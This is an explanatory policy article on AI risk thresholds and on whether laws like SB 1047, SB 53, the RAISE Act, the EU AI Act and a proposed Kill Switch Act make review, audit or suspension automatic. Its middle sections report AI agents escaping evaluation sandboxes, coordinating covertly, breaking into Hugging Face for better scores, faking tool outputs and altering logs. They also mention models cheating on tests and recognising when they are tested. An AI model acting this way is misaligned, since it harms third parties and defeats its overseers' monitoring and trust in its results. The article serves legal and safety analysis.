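# Mandatory safety review, independent audit and suspension of deployment as automatic legal responses to AI risk thresholds

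## Background: AI risk thresholds and the three legal responses

In AI law, a risk threshold is a stated level of computing power, capability, estimated harm or actual harm at which some consequence should follow for an AI model and the company that built it. Three consequences recur in bills and policy proposals: a safety review that the company must finish before releasing the model, an audit by an outside body, and a halt to the model's use until someone has dealt with the problem. The strictest version makes these consequences automatic. The law names a trigger, which is the finding or event that legally establishes that a model has crossed the threshold. Once the trigger occurs, neither an official nor the company may withhold the consequence.

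As of December 2026, few laws automatically require a safety review, an audit or a suspension when an AI system crosses a risk threshold. Some laws require companies to act, such as by publishing a document or reporting an accident. Some give an official a power but don't require its use. Others rely only on voluntary cooperation. Headlines about "kill switches" and "mandatory testing" blur these differences, so it helps to check who must do what under each law, and what happens if they don't.

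### How a frontier model reaches the public

The rules concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time. Each law defines them differently. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains that a broad definition puts needless rules on fairly harmless models, while a narrow one leaves out dangerous ones.

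A developer (the company that trains a model and decides on its release) begins by running enormous amounts of text, code and images through a cluster of specialized chips. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Lawmakers often measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, and the usual American threshold is 10²⁶. A cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second would need a million seconds at full speed, or about eleven and a half days, to reach that threshold. Training takes longer in practice because clusters run well below their maximum.

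The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on additional data, for instance so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests. Its capabilities can still change after that if someone connects it to new tools, combines it with other software or removes its safeguards.

Evaluations come next. These are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might ask the model for help with a difficult step in growing a pathogen, or direct it at a practice network to see whether it breaks in. The developer's staff do much of this testing, and outside testers do some, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US federal body that tests frontier models. If the results look bad, the developer can add safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests, and test again. A developer may also have a safety framework, which is a written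 policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when they appear.

The company's leadership then decides whether to release the model. In the United States, no regulator has to agree. Deployment means making the model available to users outside the developer, usually through an app or a paid connection to the company's servers, which lets the company limit or withdraw access later. Some developers publish the model's weights instead. Anyone can run a copy of such an open-weight model, and an order to the developer will not remove the copies others already have. The company's own staff may also have used the model for months before any release. A law that applies only at release does not cover this use, which is called internal deployment.

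### The harms behind the thresholds

The thresholds concern a short list of severe harms. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, defined them in unusual detail. Its "critical harms" included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale from a model that, with limited human oversight, does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition also covered other harms of comparable severity.

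The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Testers therefore have to work out how much a model adds to what a library and a search engine already provide, because showing that it can discuss anthrax is not enough.

The later laws in California and New York use the term "catastrophic risk" and set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They also explicitly include loss of control, which they describe as a model evading the control of its developer or user.

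Some of this has already happened. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" (Newsweek, *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI*, 2026) and wrote that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public.

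However, these incidents involve hacking and the evasion of controls, so they provide little evidence about AI help with biological or chemical weapons. A break-in at one company is also far less severe than an event that causes fifty casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

### Review, audit and suspension

A safety review is an examination of a model's risks and safeguards that must be completed before deployment. Depending on the law, the reviewer may be the developer or a public body. The review produces findings about what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains.

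An independent audit is a review by someone outside the company. In a compliance audit, the reviewer checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework and the law. In an independent risk evaluation, the reviewer judges how dangerous the model is, regardless of the framework's standards. The difference matters in practice because a developer can comply perfectly with a weak framework.

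A suspension halts deployment until the developer meets a stated condition or an authority lifts it. Restricted deployment is milder because the model stays available, with limits on who may use it, for what purposes, how fast or how much.

These measures are bundled because each leaves a gap that another can fill. Suppose a developer's tests suggest that a model could help a novice make a toxin. A review can establish whether the suspicion is right, but the reviewers may well work for a company that loses money with every week of delay. An auditor can check the reviewers and their methods, but auditing takes time, and if the model is already on sale, the public goes on using it. A suspension limits the harm in the meantime, but without a review nobody would know when to end it.

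### SB 1047: audits, a shutdown duty and a veto

California's SB 1047 included a risk threshold and a version of all three legal responses. The bill, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9 in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train, along with expensive fine-tuned versions of them. A state agency would have had to update the compute figure by January 2027 and every year after that.

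Under the California Legislature's text, a developer had to write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure before training a model. By then it also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training of the model and every copy under the developer's control. The definition did not cover downloaded copies controlled by others. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests.

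The bill would also have prohibited developers from using or releasing a covered model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. From January 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance each year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the attorney general, who could have sought an injunction, a court order to stop.

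The bill's responses were less automatic than the nickname "kill switch" suggests. It required a shutdown capability but let each developer describe the conditions for using it. The ban on release was a binding duty with a threshold, but the developer would have made the first judgment about its own model, and a court could have intervened only after the attorney general sued. No test score would have triggered a halt. The audit came closest to an automatic response because it was due every year, whether or not anyone suspected a problem.

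Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power instead of actual risk. He argued that it could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous, and that it would apply stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

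The objection is fair, because training compute is only a proxy for danger, but it less clearly justified a veto. If small models are dangerous too, that is a reason to cover them, and dropping the rules for large models does nothing about small ones. The frontier law that Newsom signed a year later also uses the 10²⁶ threshold, but changes the consequence of crossing it. Perhaps that reconciles the two decisions, since a crude threshold does less damage if it triggers paperwork rather than a ban.

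### From prohibition to disclosure

After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group, and its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) guided the next bill. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the problem it addressed as an evidence dilemma, in which legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act early or leave society exposed if they wait. The proposed solution was "trust but verify", in which companies design and disclose their own risk management and government bodies check their claims. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed the same shift in several states, where bills after SB 1047 emphasized transparency more and liability less.

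The California Legislature's *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on September 29, 2025. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish their reasons for changing it. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report summarizing their assessment of catastrophic risk. They must also report to the state on the risks of internal use. Serious incidents must be reported within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, and the act protects employees who raise concerns. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030. Lawmakers dropped this requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis (2025).

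Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, identifies the lack of a minimum level of safety as SB 53's main weakness. A company could publish a framework that amounts to doing almost nothing, or drop a commitment by publishing a new version. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws, defends starting with mandated transparency, arguing that detailed rules cannot keep up with the pace of AI.

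Both positions can be right. Disclosure gives legislators evidence they would otherwise lack, but it does not by itself keep a dangerous model from being deployed. SB 53 can do so only indirectly, by requiring developers to follow their own frameworks. If a developer promises in its framework to halt deployment at some level of risk, that promise is legally binding, at least until the developer rewrites the framework.

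New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), in June 2025. That version prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a ban similar to the one in SB 1047. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing nearly the whole text with California's. Legislators resisted, and Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, on condition that they amend it.

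The amendment became law in March 2026, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. It removed the ban on unsafe deployment and replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. The remaining requirements are mostly disclosure and incident reporting, though New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reports and created an oversight office.

In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the vetoed bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations followed in November. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office called for state safety standards, independent testing through training, development and deployment, and authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The shutdown order would apply when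 a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. These are still proposals, and even if they were adopted, an official would have to decide whether to order a shutdown.

### Where binding rules stand in December 2026

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes. The federal order on testing frontier models relies on developers' cooperation. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would override state laws on model development for three years, but Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that nobody has formally introduced it.

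Illinois is the only state that requires independent audits, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). The European Union's AI Act goes furthest on suspension, because it gives the European Commission powers over models already on the market.

| Jurisdiction | Main rule and status | Review before release | Outside audit | Halt to deployment |
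|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, in force | Duty: developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce serious risks | Power: the Commission may evaluate a model | Power: the Commission may have a model restricted or withdrawn |
| California | SB 53, in force | Duty: publish and follow a framework, disclose risk assessments | Not required | No rule; shutdown power proposed |
| New York | RAISE Act, applies from January 1, 2027 | Duty: much as in California | Not required | No rule; the 2026 amendment removed the ban |
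| Illinois | SB 315, signed July 2026 | Duty: much as in California | Duty | No rule |
| US federal | No comprehensive statute | Voluntary: testing with CAISI | Not required | No general rule |

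## What can count as a trigger

A law can tie a review, an audit or a suspension to a risk threshold only if somebody can establish that a model has crossed it. Lawmakers can choose among four kinds of threshold: the computing power used in training, what the model can do in tests, an estimate of the harm it will cause, and an incident that has already happened. These become available in roughly that order over a model's life. Computing power is easy to check but only loosely connected to danger. An incident leaves less room for argument about whether the danger is real, but a law that waits for one responds only after the danger has arrived.

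### Training compute

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, though the developer may argue that its model is an exception. California's and New York's laws set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

The developer counts the training compute, and can do most of the counting before training starts because it has to plan the run anyway. A compute threshold therefore gives earlier warning than any other. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes compute as the common first filter for finding models that need closer scrutiny, but adds that there is no standardized way to measure it.

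A training compute threshold misses some dangerous models. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, summarizes the California legislature's finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk later. Training compute also excludes the computing a model uses when it runs. A model often gets further on a problem when it can work for longer, but its training compute stays the same.

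Some bills set the threshold in dollars instead. Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, covers systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. If prices halve, a developer can use twice as many operations before the law applies, so a model that was once above the threshold can fall below it without becoming any safer. To address this, the bill has the Secretary of Homeland Security update the definition every year.

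### Measured capability

A capability threshold describes something a model must be able to do. Most existing ones are in companies' safety frameworks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of three companies. For hacking, OpenAI has two levels. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Google DeepMind has a single level, which depends on how much extra harm the model would cause. Anthropic had put off setting a threshold for hacking, and in February 2026 it dropped the category from its framework.

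The developer usually runs the tests. The results can come before release, but not before the model exists, and internal deployment may already have begun.

These thresholds sometimes have consequences. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had judged its upcoming model Astra to have reached the critical level for cyberattacks, and had paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls. But OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided on the pause. Earlier, in February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a new coding model was the company's first to reach "High" for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had then released it without keeping its own commitments, according to Fortune (2026). Both sides accepted that the model had reached the threshold but disagreed about what the company then had to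 do, which a legal trigger would have to specify.

A model's danger depends on how it is deployed as well as what it can do, so even a perfect capability test would not measure it. A model that can break into corporate networks does little harm on an isolated computer but could do a great deal as a free download. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, therefore separate capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which specify how likely and how severe a harm must be to be unacceptable. They consider risk the more principled basis but harder to assess reliably, so they recommend using risk thresholds to set the capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

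### Estimated risk

Nobody can measure expected harm directly. The developer or an outside team has to build it up from scenarios. In its simplest form, the calculation multiplies the probability of each scenario by its severity, adds up the results, and subtracts the harm to expect without the model. Anterola and colleagues split the probability into two parts, the number of attempts in a year (N) and the chance that each one succeeds (P). With h for the harm from one success, the formula is:

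Added expected harm = Σ (N × P × h) with the model − Σ (N × P × h) without it

Take a made-up model that helps with two kinds of attack.

| Scenario | Without the model | With the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware against mid-sized firms | 1,000 × 2% × $5 million = $100 million | 1,200 × 3% × $5 million = $180 million | $80 million |
| Attack on a regional power grid | 1 × 1% × $10 billion = $100 million | 1 × 3% × $10 billion = $300 million | $200 million |
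| Total | $200 million | $480 million | $280 million |

If the law set the limit at $500 million of added harm a year, this model would stay below it. If the chance of a successful grid attack with the model's help were 6% instead of 3%, the added harm would rise to $580 million and the model would be over the limit. An analyst could defend the figures in the first row, because there are plenty of records of ransomware attacks. But the outcome depends on the second row, and there is no good way to tell 3% from 6% for an attack that has hardly ever happened.

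The answer also depends on how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for ordinary public access through the company's servers, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for open weights. If limiting access to vetted customers cut the factor to 0.2, the $580 million would fall to $116 million. A risk threshold can therefore forbid one form of release and allow another, which a compute threshold cannot do.

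Raman and colleagues acknowledge that an estimate for rare events may give a wide range instead of a line. They advise leaving a margin of safety by setting the trigger well below the level of intolerable harm. In the example, the model would set off a $250 million trigger on either estimate. They also recommend comparing a model against a suitable base case, to separate minimal from substantial increases in risk. A broad group of stakeholders should settle the limits, they say. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds in place before the harm occurs.

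This is sensible advice about where to set a threshold. It is less helpful on what the threshold should measure, because their definition of intolerable risk includes inequality and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". These may well be serious harms, but it is hard to see what value anyone would give h, or how a court would decide that a model had crossed a threshold based on them.

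### One limit for several companies

Companies' thresholds differ so much that an outsider cannot easily tell whether two developers meet the same standard. Anterola and colleagues try to convert these thresholds into a common unit, added expected harm per year. They start with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack, estimate how many more attempted and successful attacks a highly capable model would cause, and assume the harm per successful attack stays the same. Their benchmark is $1 billion, taken from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

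The calculation gives about $68 billion of added harm a year if the public has access to a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public-access level to bring that harm below $1 billion.

These figures are too uncertain to put in a statute. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves and offer the figures only as illustrations. Nearly three quarters of the total comes from phishing and other low-skill crime, where defenders' own AI might cancel much of the gain. Even if it cancelled all of that gain, about $18 billion would remain. SB 53's $1 billion benchmark doesn't quite fit either, because it refers to a single incident, not a year's worth of small ones.

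The proposed trigger uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network and doesn't need the dollar figures. A model crosses the lowest threshold if it can complete all the steps at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Higher thresholds would cover finding unknown flaws and breaking into hardened targets. No model from before 2026 had completed the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten.

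Those two models are a good argument for a common limit. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High", added safeguards and set up a restricted-access program. Mythos Preview did better on the same test but triggered no cyber protocol in Anthropic's framework, because the framework had no cyber threshold. Under the common limit, both companies would have had to strengthen their safeguards.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues could not derive a number. An attacker has to succeed at several stages in a row, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If a model raises the chance of completing the planning stage from 20% to 80%, and the chance of completing all the practical stages is one in 10,000, the overall chance rises from one in 50,000 to one in 12,500. Whether that increase matters depends on the practical stages, which existing AI tests barely cover.

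Companies have handled this uncertainty with caution. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached "High" for biology although it had no definitive evidence, and Anthropic wrote of its lower threshold that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes". A legislator would have to decide whether the trigger is a finding that the model has crossed the threshold, in which case a model in doubt stays on the market, or a failure to rule that out, in which case it is taken off.

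### How tests mislead

The simplest source of error is the small number of trials. Two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, as Anterola and colleagues point out. To keep a single noisy result from activating their trigger, they require the lower end of this interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they use, one success in ten already gives a lower end of about 0.25%, so a single lucky run would be enough. The test can just as easily miss a real capability, since a model that truly succeeds one time in five will fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time. For Mythos Preview, the UK's AI Security Institute first reported three successes in ten, and a later evaluation found six.

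Results also depend on the token budget, the software around the model and the choice of tasks. On the simulated network attack, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. On CyberGym, a test that uses real software flaws, the best published score on the full set of 1,507 tasks is about 20%, while GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset that OpenAI ran with its own setup. A law that used CyberGym scores as a trigger would therefore have to specify the tasks, the budget and the tools. Specifying them makes the trigger checkable, but criminals may use a larger budget or better tools than the testers did.

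A model may also notice that it is in a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI lab, and separately examined whether the models could tell such scenarios from real deployment. If a model can, good behavior in the test is weak evidence of good behavior outside it. This matters most for tests of a model's tendencies, but a model that recognized a test could in principle also hide its capabilities.

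Cheating can instead raise scores. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks", so a high score may reflect a stolen answer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went much further than that to get a better score, and their actions showed the public more about their hacking ability than the score could have.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

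OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, to test the capabilities of several of its models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had reduced the safeguards for this purpose and confined the agents to sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

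The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these began leaving messages for one another in an internal service for fetching software packages, then used flaws in that service to reach the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them pass, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into its production systems. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which joined the attack. Most of them already had the right answers but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them, and the effort did not improve their scores.

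According to OpenAI, the agents achieved far more together than any one of them could have alone. A capability test that scores each agent separately would have missed this. The timing was also a problem for capability thresholds, because the harm occurred during the kind of test that is supposed to establish whether a model has crossed one.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models.

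An incident trigger requires no forecast, but someone has to recognize the incident. One OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Agents overloaded the package service on July 4, and OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and announced it on July 16, three days before OpenAI noticed anything suspicious. OpenAI made the connection on July 20 and disclosed it the next day.

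### Would SB 53's reporting rule apply?

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" involving any of its frontier models within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The rule doesn't depend on release, so it covers OpenAI's unreleased model. But the 15 days start at discovery, so a company that has seen several odd events without connecting them can argue that it has not yet discovered an incident.

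The law recognizes four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The California State Assembly committee analysis shows that amendments narrowed some of these categories to cases of actual harm. Nobody was killed or injured at Hugging Face, so these three don't apply.

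The remaining case is a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that the incident may meet some of these conditions but arguably not all. New York and Illinois define the term identically, so the same doubts arise in all three states.

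Their article appeared in July, before outsiders had seen the agents' records. In late August, Greenblatt and his colleagues reported that agents had deliberately faked the output of their tools in more than 7% of the transcripts examined, and that some had tried to alter logs. But the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans" and were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer. The drafters probably never considered whether fooling a developer's scoring software counts as deception "against the frontier developer".

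Arnold and Llerena read the law's exclusion for evaluations narrowly, and on their reading it does not protect OpenAI. Their reading fits the text better than the one in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception, while ExploitGym is designed to elicit hacking of assigned software.

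Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena consider a break-in with limited losses remote from the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage the law is meant to address. But OpenAI publicly called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, so it would have some trouble arguing that the incident revealed no material increase in risk. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* also reports that safety experts took the incident as a sign that the company's models had reached the critical level for hacking.

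The state took the narrow view. An official at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The evidence about faked outputs and altered logs came out more than two weeks later, and the attorney general did not sue until November. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the lawsuit blames the hack on a lack of safeguards.

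The answer would have been different under other definitions. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He may be right, since that bill required only that a model act on its own, other than at a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even without injury or deception. Whether the model had demonstrably raised that risk would have been disputed here too. The OECD's incident monitor has a much lower bar. Its AI-generated entry, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), treats the security breach itself as direct harm to property, which is enough for the monitor to count the event.

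On December 7, 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would extend the reporting rule to incidents like those of the summer and shorten the usual deadline to 24 hours. Her page for the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), says it is "unclear" whether any of the past year's incidents met SB 53's threshold. That seems a fairer description of the law than the state's unqualified no.

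### The Kill Switch Act's "covered incident"

Lieu's bill attaches a much heavier consequence to its trigger. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, the Secretary may order a company to act, up to shutting the system down. The draft is dated July 13, 2026, three days before anyone outside the two companies had heard of the break-in. Nobody wrote its wording with this case in mind, so the case is a fair test of it. The bill counts four kinds of event as covered incidents.

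| Event in the bill's definition | July 2026 incident |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down | No public evidence |
| Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | No evidence of harm on this scale |
| Concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Arguably met: agents faked tool outputs and tried to alter logs |
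| Loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend | Met: OpenAI did not intend the agents to break into another company |

In the entry on concealment, small differences in wording change what counts as a trigger. SB 53 requires that the model deceived its developer, while Lieu's bill requires only that the agents hid something from a monitoring mechanism, whether or not they wanted to mislead a person.

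But all four kinds of event count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real-world conditions and uses adversarial methods to find flaws. OpenAI's technical report describes its evaluations as running in "controlled, isolated environments", which was true until the agents got out. Hugging Face's production servers were not a controlled environment, so the break-in itself was not red-teaming.

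The main problem is the rest of the phrase, because the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". If red-teaming is structured testing that meets three requirements, then other structured testing must fail at least one of them, and that one could be the controlled environment. OpenAI could argue that its agents were still working on their assigned tasks in a scheduled evaluation, so everything they did was part of a structured test, wherever they did it. The government could reply that "outside" refers to where the conduct takes place, and that Hugging Face never agreed to be part of any test. The government's reading fits the bill's purpose better, since otherwise a developer could completely lose control of a model without any legal consequence, as long as it was testing the model at the time. But a company could still make a respectable argument in court against a shutdown order.

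OpenAI might also fall outside the bill because the main model in the incident was for internal use only. The bill applies to a company that operates a covered system, makes "such technology" available to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, the bill doesn't cover OpenAI's handling of the internal one. It might still apply through GPT-5.6 Sol, to the extent that customers could use that model, although Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for only about 5% of the activity. But this narrow reading would exempt every model in its first months on the market, because a new model has no revenue from the previous year. The Secretary could close this gap in the yearly update of the definitions. Reading "technology" as a company's whole line of models would also close it, but that meaning isn't clear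 from the text.

There is good reason to exclude some testing. Developers deliberately provoke bad behavior to find it, and models often cheat on difficult tasks. If every such episode could lead to a shutdown order, companies would have a reason to test less. The July incident suggests a better boundary, which would exclude what stays inside the test environment and count whatever reaches someone else's systems, regardless of the developer's intent. Under that wording, the break-in at Hugging Face would have been a trigger, but the agents' cheating inside OpenAI's sandboxes would not.

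How broad a trigger's definition should be also depends on the legal response it triggers. Arnold and Llerena want reporting duties to cover anything unexpected that reveals advanced capabilities or a security failure, even before anyone is harmed, because a short report takes little effort. They would keep narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. SB 53 and Lieu's bill nearly reverse this. SB 53 requires a brief report, but only after injury, catastrophe or proven deception, while Lieu's bill would let an official consider a shutdown as soon as a system pursues an unintended goal.

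## What makes a legal response automatic

Whether a legal response is automatic depends on how clear its trigger is, who has to act once the trigger occurs, and whether they may decline. Lieu's bill, for example, makes a shutdown order optional. Even if everyone had agreed that the break-in at Hugging Face was a "covered incident" under the bill, OpenAI's systems could have kept running.

### Four degrees of automaticity

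A law can attach a consequence to a trigger in four ways. The strictest is a duty that binds the developer as soon as the trigger occurs, without anyone's order. The second is a duty on an official to act. The third is a presumption, under which the consequence follows unless someone shows a good reason against it. The loosest is a discretionary power for an official to impose the consequence. Only the two duties are automatic in the strict sense, because a developer can rebut a presumption and an official can decline to use a power.

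| Degree | After the trigger | AI measure |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on the developer | The developer must act without waiting for an order | California's SB 53: a large developer whose model passes 10²⁶ operations must publish a summary of its risk assessment |
| Duty on an official | The official must act | None in EU, California, New York or Illinois law |
| Presumption | The consequence follows unless someone rebuts it | EU AI Act: a model above 10²⁵ operations counts as a systemic risk unless the developer shows otherwise |
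| Power | The official may act | EU AI Act: the Commission may have a model restricted or withdrawn |

None of these laws requires an official to suspend a model, however bad the evidence is. SB 1047 would have banned the release of unreasonably risky models, so a halt under that bill would have belonged in the strictest category.

A policy paper by Ayobami (2025), *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, proposes a similar duty with more detailed triggers. Regulators would list tasks for each of four risk levels, and a model would belong to a level if it could do any task on that level's list or an equally difficult one. One illustrative task for level 3 is fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. At that level, the developer would have to reduce the real-world risk to "medium" before deploying the model. If a model might reach level 4 before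 the next round of tests, the developer would have to add safeguards first or stop developing it.

A law can fix the consequence completely and still leave plenty of room for argument about what triggers it. Under this duty, somebody has to decide whether the safeguards have brought the risk down to "medium". If the developer decides, it keeps much of the discretion it had before. Ayobami would have accredited auditors and regulators check the answer, which helps, but they would be using their judgment too.

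### The argument for deciding in advance

The case for automatic rules has three premises. The first is that officials and companies face pressure to wait when a risk threshold is crossed. Suspending a popular model immediately disrupts its customers and reduces its developer's revenue while rivals catch up, so both will complain. If the suspension prevents a disaster, nobody can show afterwards that it did.

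Banking provides some evidence for this. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 cases of banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) reports that the three federal regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with the banks. In about half the cases, this approach neither raised the bank's capital nor fixed the underlying problem. GAO judged that the regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases, and found that banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest tools. Because the regulators chose which banks to treat strictly, the tools themselves may not explain the difference, but the results still suggest that the informal approach often failed.

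However, an official who waits is sometimes right. A fixed rule misses some harmful cases and catches some harmless ones, and even a well-designed rule can catch many harmless ones. Suppose that suspending a model costs $1 billion and leaving a dangerous one available costs $50 billion. If suspension would prevent all of the harm, it is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 50. But among models right at that threshold, 49 of every 50 suspended would be harmless. A legislature that adopted this rule would have to defend many suspensions that looked like mistakes.

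The second premise is that a rule fixed beforehand resists the pressure. Legislators can set the consequence before they know which company it will hurt, and an official who later imposes it can blame the statute. But the rule responds only to what the law measures, which may lag behind the danger. An official with discretion can act on a warning sign that legislators didn't anticipate.

The third premise is that predictability improves behavior in advance. A developer that knows what will happen at a threshold has a reason to build safeguards before reaching it. It also has a reason to avoid triggering the threshold, for instance by training a model just below a compute limit or by not measuring at all.

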